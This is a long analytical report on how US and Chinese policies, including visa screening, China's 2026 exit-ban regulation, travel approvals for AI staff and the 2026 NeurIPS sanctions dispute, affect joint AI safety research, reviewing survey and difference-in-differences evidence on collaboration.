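Congressional investigators have documented a great deal of joint work with military-linked institutions. The House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, working partly with other committees, searched for papers that acknowledged US government funding and had Chinese co-authors:

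| Report | Funder | Joint papers | With authors tied to China's defence sector |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Defense Department | About 8,800 | More than 2,000 |
| September 2025 | Defense Department | About 1,400 | About 800 |
| December 2025 | Energy Department | About 4,300 | About half |

Both 2025 reports cover June 2023 to June 2025, while the first report goes back much further. The papers come from all fields of science. In one example close to AI safety, researchers at Arizona State University and the University of Texas worked with Beihang and Shanghai Jiao Tong University on making high-stakes decisions under uncertainty. The committee argued that this work could be useful in electronic warfare and cyber defence. It could also help an AI system act cautiously when it is unsure, so it is hard to separate safety research from military research by topic alone.

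These counts show that the Pentagon paid for work that may have helped China's military researchers, but not that anyone stole anything. Most of the work was fundamental research, and anyone could read the published papers. The committee's strongest argument is that co-authors also learn things that never appear in a paper, such as which methods failed and how to run the equipment. A count of papers can't measure how much of this knowledge each side gained from the other.

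The clearest proven theft of AI technology took place at a company, Google. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Ding had copied thousands of pages about the chips and software in Google's AI supercomputers while secretly working with technology companies in China. In 2022, Xiaolang Zhang, a former Apple engineer, pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets from Apple's self-driving car project.

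Google and Apple lost secrets they had never meant to publish, and grant disclosure rules would not have applied to either engineer. Access controls and download monitoring address this kind of theft more directly. The cases are most relevant to universities when a laboratory holds a company's confidential material, as some safety groups do when they test unreleased models.

### Britain and Canada

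Britain's Academic Technology Approval Scheme requires postgraduate students and researchers in many areas of computing and engineering, including AI, to get a certificate before applying for a visa. Citizens of the European Union, the United States and several other allied countries are exempt, but Chinese citizens are not. Officials consider whether the planned work could help someone develop weapons of mass destruction or advanced conventional weapons.

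Refusals under Britain's scheme rose from 128 in 2020 to 1,104 in 2022, according to figures The Guardian obtained, which cover all nationalities. Part of the increase came from checking more subjects and more people, because Britain widened the scheme over that period, first to cover conventional military technology and then to cover employed researchers as well as students.

Canada uses its list of research organisations to restrict federal funding, not entry to the country. The first version, published in January 2024, named about 100 institutions, some 85 of them in China. Unlike Proclamation 10043, it doesn't cover past ties. Someone who left a post at Harbin Institute of Technology in 2020 could therefore join a federally funded AI safety project in Montreal but still be refused a US visa to join one at Berkeley.

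## China's limits on researchers' travel and foreign contacts

No Chinese law requires AI researchers in general to get permission before going abroad, but according to news reports, officials have told some leading researchers that they must. A regulation in force since September 2026 also lets ministries bar people who have broken technology export rules from leaving the country. There seems to be no public case of China keeping an AI safety researcher from a meeting, though such a case might never become public.

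### The 2026 exit-entry regulation

The State Council, China's cabinet, approved the regulation on 29 June 2026 and published it on 31 July as Decree 841, according to The Star's *China to tighten entry and exit controls from Sept 15* (2026). Much of the 19-article regulation is unrelated to technology, including its provisions on warnings about dangerous destinations and on agents who arrange visas.

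Article 4 sets out three grounds for barring a Chinese citizen from leaving, here taken from the translation in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026):

| Ground | Who decides | Length of ban |
|---|---|---|
| Police detention for getting travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years after the penalty ends |
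| Unlawful activity abroad that endangers national security and interests | A State Council department, or a provincial government after an embassy or similar body has verified the facts | Six months to three years after returning to China |
| Breaking export-control or technology-trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | The commerce ministry and other State Council departments | Not stated |

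The technology clause in the last row is the most likely to affect AI researchers. It doesn't require a court or regulator to have punished the person first, and it sets no maximum length for the exit ban. Song and Guan (2026), in *In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841*, a commentary from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, stress that the clause applies only if the person has broken a rule and the violation may endanger security. On their reading, the authorities can't bar someone from leaving just because of their job or employer.

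The Exit and Entry Administration Law already let State Council departments stop citizens from leaving China if their departure might endanger national security or interests. In March 2026, before the regulation existed, the Financial Times reported that China had barred two co-founders of the AI company Manus from leaving while it investigated the company's $2 billion sale to Meta. Manus had moved from China to Singapore. CISTEC, a Japanese centre that advises on trade controls, says in its note *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026) that the regulation now gives such bans a clear legal basis.

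The regulation also requires the authority that imposes a ban to give the person written notice of the facts, the reasons, the legal basis and the ways to seek redress. In Chinese administrative law, redress usually means asking for an official review or suing. But the authority can withhold the notice if it might affect national security or a criminal investigation. Officials could easily use this exception for AI researchers, since the technology clause is itself about security. A researcher who learns of a ban at the airport and is given no reasons has little basis for an appeal.

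The human rights group HRIC (2026) highlights the rule that people can be barred from leaving China because of their conduct abroad, as judged by embassies and provincial governments. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has said that the rules target people involved in illegal cross-border activity, not ordinary travellers, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026).

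Foreigners who give false information in a visa application can be barred from entering China for one to five years, and China can also refuse entry to people on its sanctions lists. Whoever writes an invitation letter is responsible for its accuracy, so a Chinese university has good reason to describe a foreign visitor's work precisely. CISTEC says that under the older law, China can stop foreigners from leaving if they are suspects or defendants in a criminal case, or if another law or regulation provides a reason. In July 2025, China confirmed that it had barred Mao Chenyue, a US-based banker at Wells Fargo, from leaving because of a criminal case.

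China doesn't publish a list of exit bans. Safeguard Defenders, a human rights group in Spain, found about 136,000 court verdicts imposing them in 2025 and a tenfold rise over five years, according to *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026), a report from Canada's Globe and Mail. Ministries, not courts, decide on bans under the technology clause, so a count of verdicts would not include them.

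### Reports of travel approval

In March 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials were advising leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers not to visit the United States. According to GZERO Media's summary, *China warns AI executives over US travel*, the warnings came from officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang province and were not a ban. The officials reportedly feared that travellers might reveal how far Chinese AI had advanced, or that the United States might detain them as bargaining chips.

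The same month, The Information, an American technology news site, reported that DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was holding the passports of key research and development staff. NDTV, relaying the report, said they could not go abroad without approval. According to The Decoder, nobody had confirmed whether the order came from the company or the government, or how many people it affected. DeepSeek had about 130 employees at the time and High-Flyer about 200, so the order could have affected at most about 330 people.

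Bloomberg reported on 26 May 2026 that government agencies had told some founders, researchers and executives at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, that they needed official approval before any trip abroad. ThePrint carries the full report as *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent at firms like Alibaba* (2026). Officials reportedly chose people by their importance to the country rather than by rank or employer. Some private-sector engineers previously had to report their trips but did not always need permission.

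The many headlines that week trace back to one set of anonymous Bloomberg sources, described as "people familiar with the matter". China's industry ministry, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond to Bloomberg's questions. Reuters passed on the story the same day but could not immediately verify it (Ghosh, 2026, *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*). Fortune also relied on Bloomberg (Nusca, 2026, *China restricts travel for top AI talent*).

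In September 2026, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips. Officials planned to add more people over time. Newtalk, a Taiwanese news site, noted in *怕都跑去美國？ 北京擴大科技人才出境限制令* (2026) that the rule was not a total ban and that it was unclear whether it covered the families of everyone on the list.

The Wall Street Journal, The Information, the Financial Times and Bloomberg have each reported limits on AI company staff, so some restrictions very probably exist. Their extent is much less certain, since no published figure shows how many people need approval or how often officials refuse it.

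The reported approvals also don't fit the new regulation. Song and Guan say that it creates no general approval system, and its technology clause applies only if there has been a violation, whereas Bloomberg's sources describe people who need permission because they are valuable. The approvals may rest on older secrecy rules or on private instructions from officials to companies. Border officers can enforce a travel ban only after a competent authority has imposed it and notified them, so an engineer who lacks only the employer's approval might get on the plane and lose the job afterwards.

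### Whom the limits reach

Company engineers seem to face the newest limits. Asia Times also interprets the regulation as an attempt to stop experienced engineers from taking know-how out of export-controlled industries.

China has restricted the travel of prominent university researchers for years, according to Bloomberg. Chinese secrecy law requires people with access to state secrets to get approval before going abroad, and they remain under restrictions for a period after leaving the post. Managers at publicly funded universities and research institutes can also count as public officials, whose employers may keep their passports and require approval for private trips. A laboratory director at Tsinghua may therefore need permission to travel when a postdoctoral researcher there does not.

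The limits on a safety researcher's travel depend a lot on the employer. Someone who trains Alibaba's models to refuse dangerous requests may know as much about how the company builds them as its other leading engineers do, and officials would have the same reasons to restrict that person's travel. A scholar who writes about international agreements on AI knows few technical secrets. Some people in the field can still make trips abroad, since a delegation from Concordia AI visited OpenAI in October 2026, a month after the regulation took effect, though Concordia tests models and does not develop them.

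The closest known case involves DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who turned down an invitation to the February 2025 AI summit in Paris, according to The Wall Street Journal. It isn't clear whether officials were involved in his decision. CnAISDA, the coalition of Chinese safety institutions, launched in Paris that week, so other Chinese participants did travel.

The lack of a known refusal is weak evidence that none has happened. A researcher who can't get approval to travel may tell the organisers that the dates don't work, and speaking publicly about a refusal could make the next application harder. Organisers of closed meetings could help by recording how many invited guests from China cancelled or joined by video, without naming them.

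### Approval, data and money at home

Researchers in China can need permission to work with foreigners even if they don't travel abroad. No published Chinese law appears to require government approval for every joint AI paper, but exporting technologies on a controlled list requires a licence. In 2020, China added several AI technologies to the list, including some for speech recognition and content recommendation. Its Export Control Law also applies when a Chinese citizen or organisation gives a controlled item to a foreigner inside China, much like the American deemed-export rule.

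Most tests of whether a model behaves safely aren't clearly on the list of controlled technologies, but companies may review them anyway. Song and Guan advise technology firms to check whether cloud storage, remote access or even a conversation could transfer controlled technology abroad, and to review plans for joint research when an employee leaves to take part in it. A Chinese company lawyer who follows this advice may be as cautious about a harmless joint paper as an American compliance office would be.

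China has separate rules for scientific data. Since 2018, researchers who need to send data from government-funded work to a foreign journal have had to submit the data to their own institution first. Rules from March 2024 made ordinary academic exchange easier by exempting data produced in academic cooperation if they contain no personal information and no "important data", a category that covers data whose leak could harm national security or the economy.

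Suppose a team in Beijing wants to study with colleagues at Berkeley how chatbots respond to people in distress. A set of invented test questions can go abroad freely. Real conversations are harder, because people tell chatbots about their health and their finances, which Chinese law treats as sensitive personal information:

- If the data contain sensitive information about fewer than 10,000 people, the team generally needs a standard contract with the foreign recipient or an official certification.
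- From 10,000 people upwards, it needs a government security assessment.

The team could avoid both by making the data truly anonymous, though that is difficult with long personal conversations.

Under a law in force since 2017, a foreign non-profit that wants to operate in mainland China must either register an office with the public security authorities (the police) or run a temporary activity with an eligible Chinese partner. Registering an office requires a Chinese sponsor from an official list. A temporary activity can normally last up to a year, and the partner can be, for example, a public institution or a registered non-profit. Companies don't qualify, so a Chinese safety group registered as a company can't be the partner. Chinese organisations may not accept funding for activities from a foreign non-profit that has neither registered an office nor arranged a temporary activity in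 this way.

Different rules govern exchanges between foreign and Chinese universities, so Oxford can run a project with Tsinghua more easily than a Californian charity can fund a small independent group in Beijing. This supports Nick Corvino's argument that China's rules push safety work into established institutions. It also means that Western funders have few legal ways to pay for independent research in China.

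Informal pressure can also limit contact. For example, the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) responded to the March 2026 NeurIPS dispute with a boycott.

### The Chinese case for the limits

Chinese officials worry that American companies will hire away the people who know how to build advanced AI, or buy the companies they work for. The Manus sale would have given Meta staff and technology, and Meta had already filled much of its new laboratory with Chinese-born researchers the year before. The fear of detention also has a precedent in the case of Meng Wanzhou, a senior executive of the Chinese technology company Huawei. Canada arrested her in 2018 at the request of the United States, and she spent almost three years fighting extradition.

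The United States also restricts what researchers may share with foreigners, and the conviction of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, shows that engineers can take valuable secrets with them. But American export rules mainly control technology and leave citizens free to travel. Travel limits also prevent conversations that reveal no secrets, including ones about how to test a model for dangerous behaviour.

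The limits may also fail to keep talent in China. Bloomberg points out that engineers with international ambitions may leave China earlier in their careers, before they become important enough to need approval. Nusca reported that Damien Ma, a co-author of the Carnegie study of NeurIPS authors, told a Singapore newspaper that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent.

Some state-linked commentators distrust safety cooperation itself. Bloomberg columnist Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, warned in 2026 that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. In July, President Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control but also objected to "overstretching the national security concept". Thorbecke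 infers that officials fear AI safety could be used to justify more restrictions, as national security was for blacklists and chip controls.

The suspicion is reasonable when the proposal is to slow down. The strongest American models are ahead of the Chinese ones, so if both countries stopped at their present level, the United States would keep its lead. The suspicion is a much weaker reason to oppose sharing a method for detecting deception, which either country can use without giving anything up.

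A warning from a state-linked account is not a government decision to avoid talks. China agreed to a standing dialogue with the United States in September 2026, the same month Thorbecke's column appeared. Such warnings could still affect individual researchers, because a university official who has read them may hesitate to approve a trip to a safety meeting in California. There is no direct evidence of how often this happens.

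### Visas and grants for foreign scientists

China is trying to attract researchers from abroad even as it limits departures. In October 2025 it introduced the K visa for young science and technology graduates, who can apply without an invitation from a Chinese employer. The older R visa, for senior specialists, can last up to ten years and allows stays of up to 180 days. Citizens of France, Germany and many other countries can visit for 30 days without a visa, including for exchanges.

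The National Natural Science Foundation of China, the country's main funder of basic research, offers grants to foreign scientists who work at Chinese institutions. It also runs a programme for young researchers returning from abroad, most of whom are Chinese.

So far, these offers seem to have attracted few Americans, since the Carnegie study found few American-trained researchers in China. But short visits may do more for safety research than permanent moves, because a foreign scientist in Beijing can meet engineers who would need approval to travel abroad. US rules on disclosure and foreign talent programmes make accepting a Chinese grant riskier for an American.

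## Surveys and comparisons that test whether scrutiny reduces joint research

American scrutiny of scientists with ties to China probably caused part of the decline in joint research after 2018. The best evidence comes from studies that compare scientists who had collaborators in the other country with similar scientists whose collaborators were elsewhere. These studies find a small drop in papers and a larger drop in citations, but they mostly cover biomedicine and the physical sciences. There appears to be no such study of AI safety.

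### Surveys of scientists

Between December 2021 and March 2022, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,304 academics of Chinese descent at American universities. Their paper, *Caught in the Crossfire*, appeared in the journal PNAS in 2023. The main results were:

- 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers in the United States.
- 65% worried about collaborating with China.
- 42% were afraid of conducting research.
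- 61% had thought about leaving the country.
- 45% of those who had held federal grants had considered not applying for more.

The 72% combines 51% who felt unsafe with 21% who were unsure. The question about grants was whether people had considered avoiding them "due to the current political climate", wording that suggested a cause to respondents.

Engineers and computer scientists were among the most fearful. After adjusting for rank, sex and type of university, their odds of being afraid to conduct research were about twice those of mathematicians and physical scientists. They were also more likely to consider avoiding federal grants.

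The Asian American Scholar Forum, a non-profit founded in response to the arrest of Gang Chen of MIT, distributed the survey through its members and Chinese-American professional associations. The response rate is unknown, and people who felt affected by investigations were probably more likely to answer. Xie and colleagues warn that this would exaggerate the results.

A smaller University of Michigan survey, which Xie and colleagues use as a check, went to 927 members of Asian and Chinese faculty associations at five universities in summer 2021. Of the 295 (32%) who responded in full, 59% did not feel safe. If everyone else invited felt safe, the share who did not would be 19% of those invited, which is a rough lower limit.

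Scientists can feel unsafe without ending a project. Many have said in surveys that they have thought about leaving the United States, but most of the leading Chinese AI researchers who were there in 2019 stayed. The University of Arizona's 2021 survey measured behaviour. It had 1,949 respondents, about half of them with Chinese surnames, but a response rate of only 6.8%. *Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) cites the survey's finding that 16% of scientists with recent research involving China had ended or suspended a collaboration early. Of these, 61% said they wanted to distance themselves from partners in China because of the China Initiative, which was the most common reason. Those who gave this reason were about one in ten of the scientists with such research.

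These scientists were giving up partnerships they valued. In the survey for the Committee of 100's *Racial Profiling Among Scientists* (2021), 86% of Chinese respondents and 76% of the others said that collaborating with Chinese scientists was important for their own research.

No similar survey of computer scientists from 2025 or 2026 seems to exist, but a recent experiment tested how scientists judge joint projects. Scientists considered a proposal for unclassified research with a partner in either Germany or China, chosen at random. *The China Penalty Is Quietly Reshaping American Science*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, reports that 48% of scientists would fund the German project without conditions, but only 30% would fund the Chinese one. Few rejected the Chinese project outright (4.5%, compared with 1.9% for the German one). Most would fund it with conditions,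 such as the partner having no military affiliation. Because the country was assigned at random, it must account for the difference. The experiment can't show how the same scientists would treat a real proposal from someone they know.

### How a difference-in-differences study works

Several sources infer the effect of policy from timing alone. ASPI notes that joint research began to fall just as the China Initiative began, and concludes that such policies are working. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) similarly attributes a fall in the share of machine learning papers with international co-authors between 2020 and 2024 to political tension, but many other things changed in those years.

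Xie and colleagues counted 196 moves from the United States to China by Chinese scientists in engineering and computer science in 2018, and 298 in 2021, a rise of 52%. Most of that rise would have happened if the earlier trend had continued, because the number of moves had already been growing by about 12% a year since 2010, compared with about 15% a year after 2018.

A difference-in-differences study deals with this by adding a comparison group. Here is an invented example. A funding agency starts investigating scientists with ties to China, and a researcher compares the average number of papers that two groups of American scientists publish each year:

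| Invented example | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists with co-authors in China | 5.0 | 4.8 | −0.2 |
| Scientists with co-authors only in Europe | 4.0 | 4.4 | +0.4 |

The estimated effect is the first change minus the second:

(4.8 − 5.0) − (4.4 − 4.0) = −0.6

If the first group had followed the same trend as the second, it would have reached 5.4 papers a year. It published 4.8, or 11% fewer. A simple before-and-after comparison would have shown a drop of only 0.2 papers a year. The first group's higher starting output doesn't matter, because the method compares changes rather than levels.

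The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the investigations. Researchers can check whether the groups moved in parallel in earlier years, but they can't prove that the groups would have continued to do so. The estimate will be wrong if something else affected only one group at the same time. For example, if China closed its borders that year, scientists with Chinese partners would publish fewer papers even if nobody had investigated them.

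### Investigations of American biomedical scientists

*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) studied investigations by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research. In August 2018, the NIH's director asked universities to look into foreign influence and undisclosed foreign funding. By July 2021, the investigations had involved at least 214 scientists, and about 90% of the cases concerned links to China.

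The team compared 35,140 senior life scientists who had published with someone in China between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 whose foreign co-authors were all in other countries. After 2018, the first group's output of biomedical papers fell by about 2% relative to the second group's, and citations to those papers fell by about 10%. The two groups had followed similar trends until then.

The losses were about as large at universities with no publicly known investigation as at those with one. This suggests that the investigations affected many scientists who had not been accused of anything. Jia and colleagues can't tell whether citations fell because the work got worse or because other scientists became less willing to cite it.

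The study is weaker evidence on joint papers. Scientists with ties to China wrote fewer papers with Chinese colleagues after 2018, and did not replace them with papers written with partners elsewhere. But the comparison group had, by definition, written no papers with Chinese colleagues up to 2018, so it can't show how many such partnerships would have ended anyway.

### Researchers in China with American co-authors

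Aghion and colleagues studied researchers in China, including 23,662 who had relied heavily on American co-authors and 17,858 who had relied heavily on Europeans. They compared how much each group kept working with its old partner region between 2013 and 2021. This comparison is better for testing the effect of scrutiny because, if partnerships normally fade at the same rate in both groups, that fading cancels out.

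After 2018, the number of papers with American co-authors fell by about 7% relative to the European comparison, with each paper weighted by the American share of its authors. The fall was about 14% for papers in top journals. The American share of co-authors on all Chinese papers fell by roughly twice as much, in relative terms, as the collaborations of the researchers in this study. Aghion and colleagues suggest this is because many of the lost partnerships were new, while the researchers in their sample had older ties.

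Their other results support this explanation. The chance of publishing with a new or recent American co-author fell by 1.8 percentage points, from about 24.5%, while the chance of publishing with a long-standing one rose by 1.5 points. Researchers found new partners outside the United States, but the new partners had weaker citation records. Overall, the researchers who had relied on Americans published only about 1% fewer papers, but lost 6% of their citations and 9% of their papers in top journals.

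The analysis covers 16 fields, including computer science. The losses were largest in fields that Americans dominate, and materials science, energy and chemical engineering were among the worst affected. The top-journal measure suits AI poorly, because AI researchers publish much of their best work at conferences.

The estimate has two limitations. First, it covers everything the United States did in 2018 to restrict joint research, including the NIH investigations, so it can't isolate the effect of the Justice Department's prosecutions. Second, the two groups followed parallel trends before 2018 only after adjustment for differences such as field and seniority. A test using 2010 as the policy's start date found no break in the trend that year, which makes it less likely that the estimate is a statistical accident.

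### Effects on students and funding

*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) found that ethnically Chinese students became 15% less likely to enter American doctoral programmes after 2016. Ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States became 8–11% less productive and were 10% more likely to stop publishing. The study covers science and engineering broadly and infers ethnicity from names.

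Many of these effects began around 2016, two years before the China Initiative. They also affected people with Chinese surnames and Western first names, many of whom probably grew up in America. Flynn and colleagues conclude that perceived hostility contributed more to these effects than formal rules did. If they are right, ending a programme such as the China Initiative would not necessarily bring back the lost students and partnerships.

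Flynn and colleagues studied researchers in China who had relied on American science in their own work, whether or not they had American co-authors, and found little or no decline in their productivity. This is compatible with the apparently conflicting finding of Aghion and colleagues, because researchers who lose American co-authors can still read American papers.

Scientists who had worked with China also lost funding. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared 6,926 US-based scientists who had published at least three papers with Chinese colleagues to 13,685 matched scientists who had worked only with other countries. The first group received 17.5% less federal funding a year after tensions rose. By the end of 2021, 8% of them had stopped publishing, compared with 5% of the others, and the departures were concentrated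 in fields that included engineering and computing.

The funding data don't show whether these scientists applied less often or failed more often. Both are plausible. Many scientists told Xie and colleagues that they had considered not applying, and the experiment with German and Chinese partners suggests that reviewers would be more cautious about some of the proposals that were still submitted.

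### What interviews add

AI researchers in the United States describe similar caution. Ren Mengye of New York University told The Wire China in 2026 that people were concerned about "whether they should even give a talk at Chinese universities". The computer science professor who feared unwanted scrutiny said it was now very hard to find any applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University.

These interviews are good evidence that some AI researchers avoid contact because they fear scrutiny, a motive that paper counts can't show. But two people are too few to show how common the behaviour is, and a reporter writing about strained relations is more likely to quote someone who has felt the strain.

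The professor's account of applications is also weaker evidence about causes than Ren's account of talks. Researchers know why they turned down an invitation, but the professor doesn't know whether a student in Beijing who never applied feared a visa refusal or preferred a good laboratory at home.

Jia and colleagues interviewed 12 scientists, mostly in the life sciences and medicine. Most were reluctant to start or continue projects with China. Some felt they had to choose between federal grants and Chinese partners, because a mistake on a disclosure form could bring intense scrutiny. Several had relied on equipment in China or recruited students through their partners there. The interviews help explain why the scientists' work suffered, but they are most useful alongside data on a larger group.

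### Other explanations

COVID-19 stopped most travel between China and the United States from early 2020, just after the new scrutiny began. In the NIH study, the gap between scientists with Chinese partners and the comparison group appeared in 2019, before the pandemic. The later years are harder to interpret because China's closed borders affected the first group more. Aghion and colleagues largely avoid this problem because both of their groups were in China and faced the same Chinese border rules. The pandemic therefore probably made the decline worse but did not cause all of it.

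Stronger research in China probably explains much of the fall in the share of Chinese papers with foreign co-authors. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) finds that China's international collaboration kept growing slowly while its domestic output grew much faster, and that collaboration did not drop in computer science or engineering. This counts against a general collapse in collaboration, but the study looks at China's partners in all countries, so new work with Europeans could hide a loss of work with Americans.

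Better opportunities at home also draw researchers back to China, although Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told Times Higher Education that pay in Silicon Valley is often two or three times as high. Simon argues that American policy contributed to this return, because limits on access to American training pushed China to improve its own laboratories and attract scientists back.

Aghion and colleagues found that researchers with American partners lost more of their old collaborations than those with European partners. China's growth doesn't explain this difference well, because both groups could turn to the same growing pool of Chinese colleagues.

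**Secrecy at companies.** AI companies now publish less about their best models. OpenAI withheld the size and training methods of GPT-4 in 2023. A company that publishes less will also write fewer joint papers, whatever its view of China. Secrecy can't explain much of the effect in the NIH study or in Aghion and colleagues' data, which end in 2021 and come mostly from other fields, but it could matter a great deal for AI since then. Researchers could test this by checking whether American companies' papers with European universities fell as much as their papers with Chinese ones, but no one seems to have published such a study.

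**Career incentives.** In March 2020 China stopped encouraging its academics to publish in international journals, according to Flynn and colleagues. This could reduce the value of a foreign co-author, but it applied to researchers with European and American partners alike. In 2026 CAST, the national science association, went further and said it would not count papers at that year's NeurIPS conference when assessing scientists. A Chinese researcher might therefore avoid a joint paper there without fearing the American government.

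**American funding cuts.** *Before the Exodus?* (Azoulay, Sadun and Scur, 2026) surveyed 916 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in biomedicine after the US government froze or ended many research grants in early 2025. The share who said they were likely to stay in the United States was 21 percentage points lower than the share who recalled being likely to stay six months earlier. Chinese scientists who leave now may be leaving for the same reasons as other scientists.

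### Evidence on AI safety

The only direct evidence on joint AI safety research is paper counts, which do not test causes. China's continued lead in the chart by Bucknall and colleagues shows that scrutiny did not end this work, but the chart does not show how many more joint papers there would have been without scrutiny.

The biomedical results could overstate how much scrutiny reduces joint safety research. Many Western safety researchers work for companies or receive money from private donors, so they have less reason to fear losing a federal grant. They also rarely need a partner's laboratory equipment and can test an openly available model wherever they are.

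On the other hand, computer scientists reported more fear than most other scientists. Aghion and colleagues found that old partnerships survived better than new ones, which is a bad sign for a young field in which many researchers have yet to form their first partnership abroad. Scrutiny probably prevented some joint safety papers, though I can only guess how many.

Researchers could test directly whether scrutiny reduces joint research by comparing American safety authors who had Chinese co-authors before 2018 with those who had British ones. They would track how often each group kept writing with its old partners. The groups would be small, so only a large effect would be distinguishable from chance.

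A proposed American rule could provide a clearer test. It would in effect extend the ban on using NASA money for bilateral work with China to all federal science funding, according to *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026), in which the Chinese state newspaper Global Times summarizes a Washington Post report. If the rule takes effect in December 2026 as planned, researchers could compare safety groups that depend on federal grants with those that rely on private money.

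## Chinese participation in machine learning conferences and safety workshops

Chinese institutions contribute about as much as American ones to the leading machine learning conferences, or more by most counts. In March 2026 a mistaken rule at NeurIPS seemed to shut out some Chinese companies, and Chinese scientific bodies called for a boycott. NeurIPS corrected the rule within four days, but CAST, China's national science association, kept its measures in place. There seem to be no published figures on whether Chinese participation in NeurIPS fell in 2026, or on how many Chinese researchers take part in safety workshops.

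### Why conferences matter

Machine learning researchers build their reputations mainly by publishing at three annual conferences, rather than in journals as in most sciences. The conferences are NeurIPS, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Volunteers review the papers, and the organisers reject about three-quarters of them. NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions in 2025 (NeurIPS 2025). A few accepted papers can get a doctoral student a job, and companies send recruiters to find such students.

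New partnerships also start at conferences. A student from Fudan and a student from Oxford who have both found ways to make a chatbot ignore its safety training might present posters side by side, compare results that afternoon, and write their next paper together. Aghion and colleagues found that new partnerships with Americans have suffered more than old ones, so missing a conference could do more damage by preventing new partnerships than by keeping existing colleagues apart.

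### Who writes the papers

Dmytro Lopushanskyy, a computer scientist in Seattle, counted the papers at ICLR 2026 in several ways. A chart from this analysis went viral because it put China far ahead, but another of the counts shows a tie, as South China Morning Post's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026) reported:

| Counting method | Mainland China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| One full credit for every institution on a paper (top 50 institutions) | About 44% | About 32% |
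| One credit per paper, split among its institutions | 28.1% | 28.3% |

The first method gives more credit to countries whose papers list many institutions. A paper by four Chinese universities counts four times for China, while a paper by Stanford alone counts once for the United States. The first row also leaves out smaller institutions, which probably explains why China, Hong Kong, the United States and Europe together account for almost everything in it.

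Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview*, a page of conference statistics, lists 12,046 for China and 9,058 for the United States. These must be counts of authors, since the conference accepted fewer than 5,300 papers. They are consistent with the Carnegie study's finding that 41% of the authors worked in China and 34% in the United States.

The blog post *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026) gives a much lower figure and puts mainland institutions' share of NeurIPS papers at 12–15%. That can't be right if Paper Copilot's figures are even roughly correct, because each of those papers would need at least 15 authors in China.

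Sources also differ on whether Tsinghua or Google ranks first, mostly because they cover different conferences. At ICML 2025, Google led Tsinghua by 543 to 473 in Paper Copilot's *ICML 2025 Venue Overview*. At NeurIPS five months later, Tsinghua led with 859, followed by Peking University with 607 and Google with 550. AI World, a project that maps the AI industry, also ranked Tsinghua first at NeurIPS 2025 but put Google second, KrASIA reported. AI World counts each institution once per paper, according to *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025), so a paper with six Peking University authors counts once in AI World's ranking and six times in Paper Copilot's.

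ICML 2026 received 24,661 submissions and accepted 6,552, but its fact sheet does not break these numbers down by country (ICML, 2026). There seems to be no published figure for the Chinese share.

Chinese researchers are less prominent among attendees. ICLR 2026 had 1,804 participants from China and 2,375 from the United States, including those who joined online, according to ICLR (2026). China had 24% fewer participants, although the two countries contributed equally to the papers under the split-credit method. Visas, cost and Chinese travel approvals may help explain the gap, and American companies probably send many people who have no paper to present.

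### The NeurIPS dispute, day by day

- **23 March 2026:** NeurIPS published its handbook for authors and reviewers. It said that US law prohibited "services", including peer review and publishing, to people who represented sanctioned institutions, so the conference could not accept their papers. A link led to a search tool run by the US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC.
- **25 March:** The China Computer Federation (CCF), the main professional society for Chinese computer scientists, called on Chinese researchers not to submit papers or review for the conference. According to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026), the CCF urged them to stay away unless the rule changed.
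- **26 March:** Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, announced a refusal to review for NeurIPS that year. Tan had no link to a sanctioned institution but called the policy absurd, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*.
- **27 March:** CAST stopped funding attendance at the conference and said it would discount the papers in its own grant competitions. Soon afterwards NeurIPS reversed the rule and apologised, as Baptista reported for Reuters.

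According to an AI-generated digest on Caixin's website, others who turned down work for the conference included Tu Zhaopeng and Chang Heng of the Chinese technology company Tencent, and Jiang Nan of the University of Illinois, who had reviewed for it since 2020. The Chinese Association of Automation also called for a boycott. *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (The Star, 2026) reports that CAST accused NeurIPS in a commentary of "injecting political hegemony into academic exchange".

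In its apology, NeurIPS (2026) blamed a miscommunication between the foundation that runs the conference and its lawyers. The handbook had linked to a tool that covered far more restrictions than the foundation had to follow. This explanation is plausible because the corrected rule matches what Baptista describes as the conference's earlier practice, and the extra restrictions in the tool have little to do with reviewing papers.

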